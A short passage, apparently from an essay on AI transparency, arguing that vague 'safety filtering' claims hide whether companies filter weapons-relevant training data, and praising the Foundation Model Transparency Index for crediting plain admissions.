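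If readers assume that "safety filtering" covers weapons-relevant data, a company without a weapons filter gets the same credit as one that built a good filter, and the company with the good filter has less reason to publish its results. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses a better rule. It gives no credit for vague statements but usually awards the point when a company plainly says it doesn't do something. The graders found such admissions exceedingly rare. If companies without a weapons filter routinely said so, readers could reasonably assume that the others had one.
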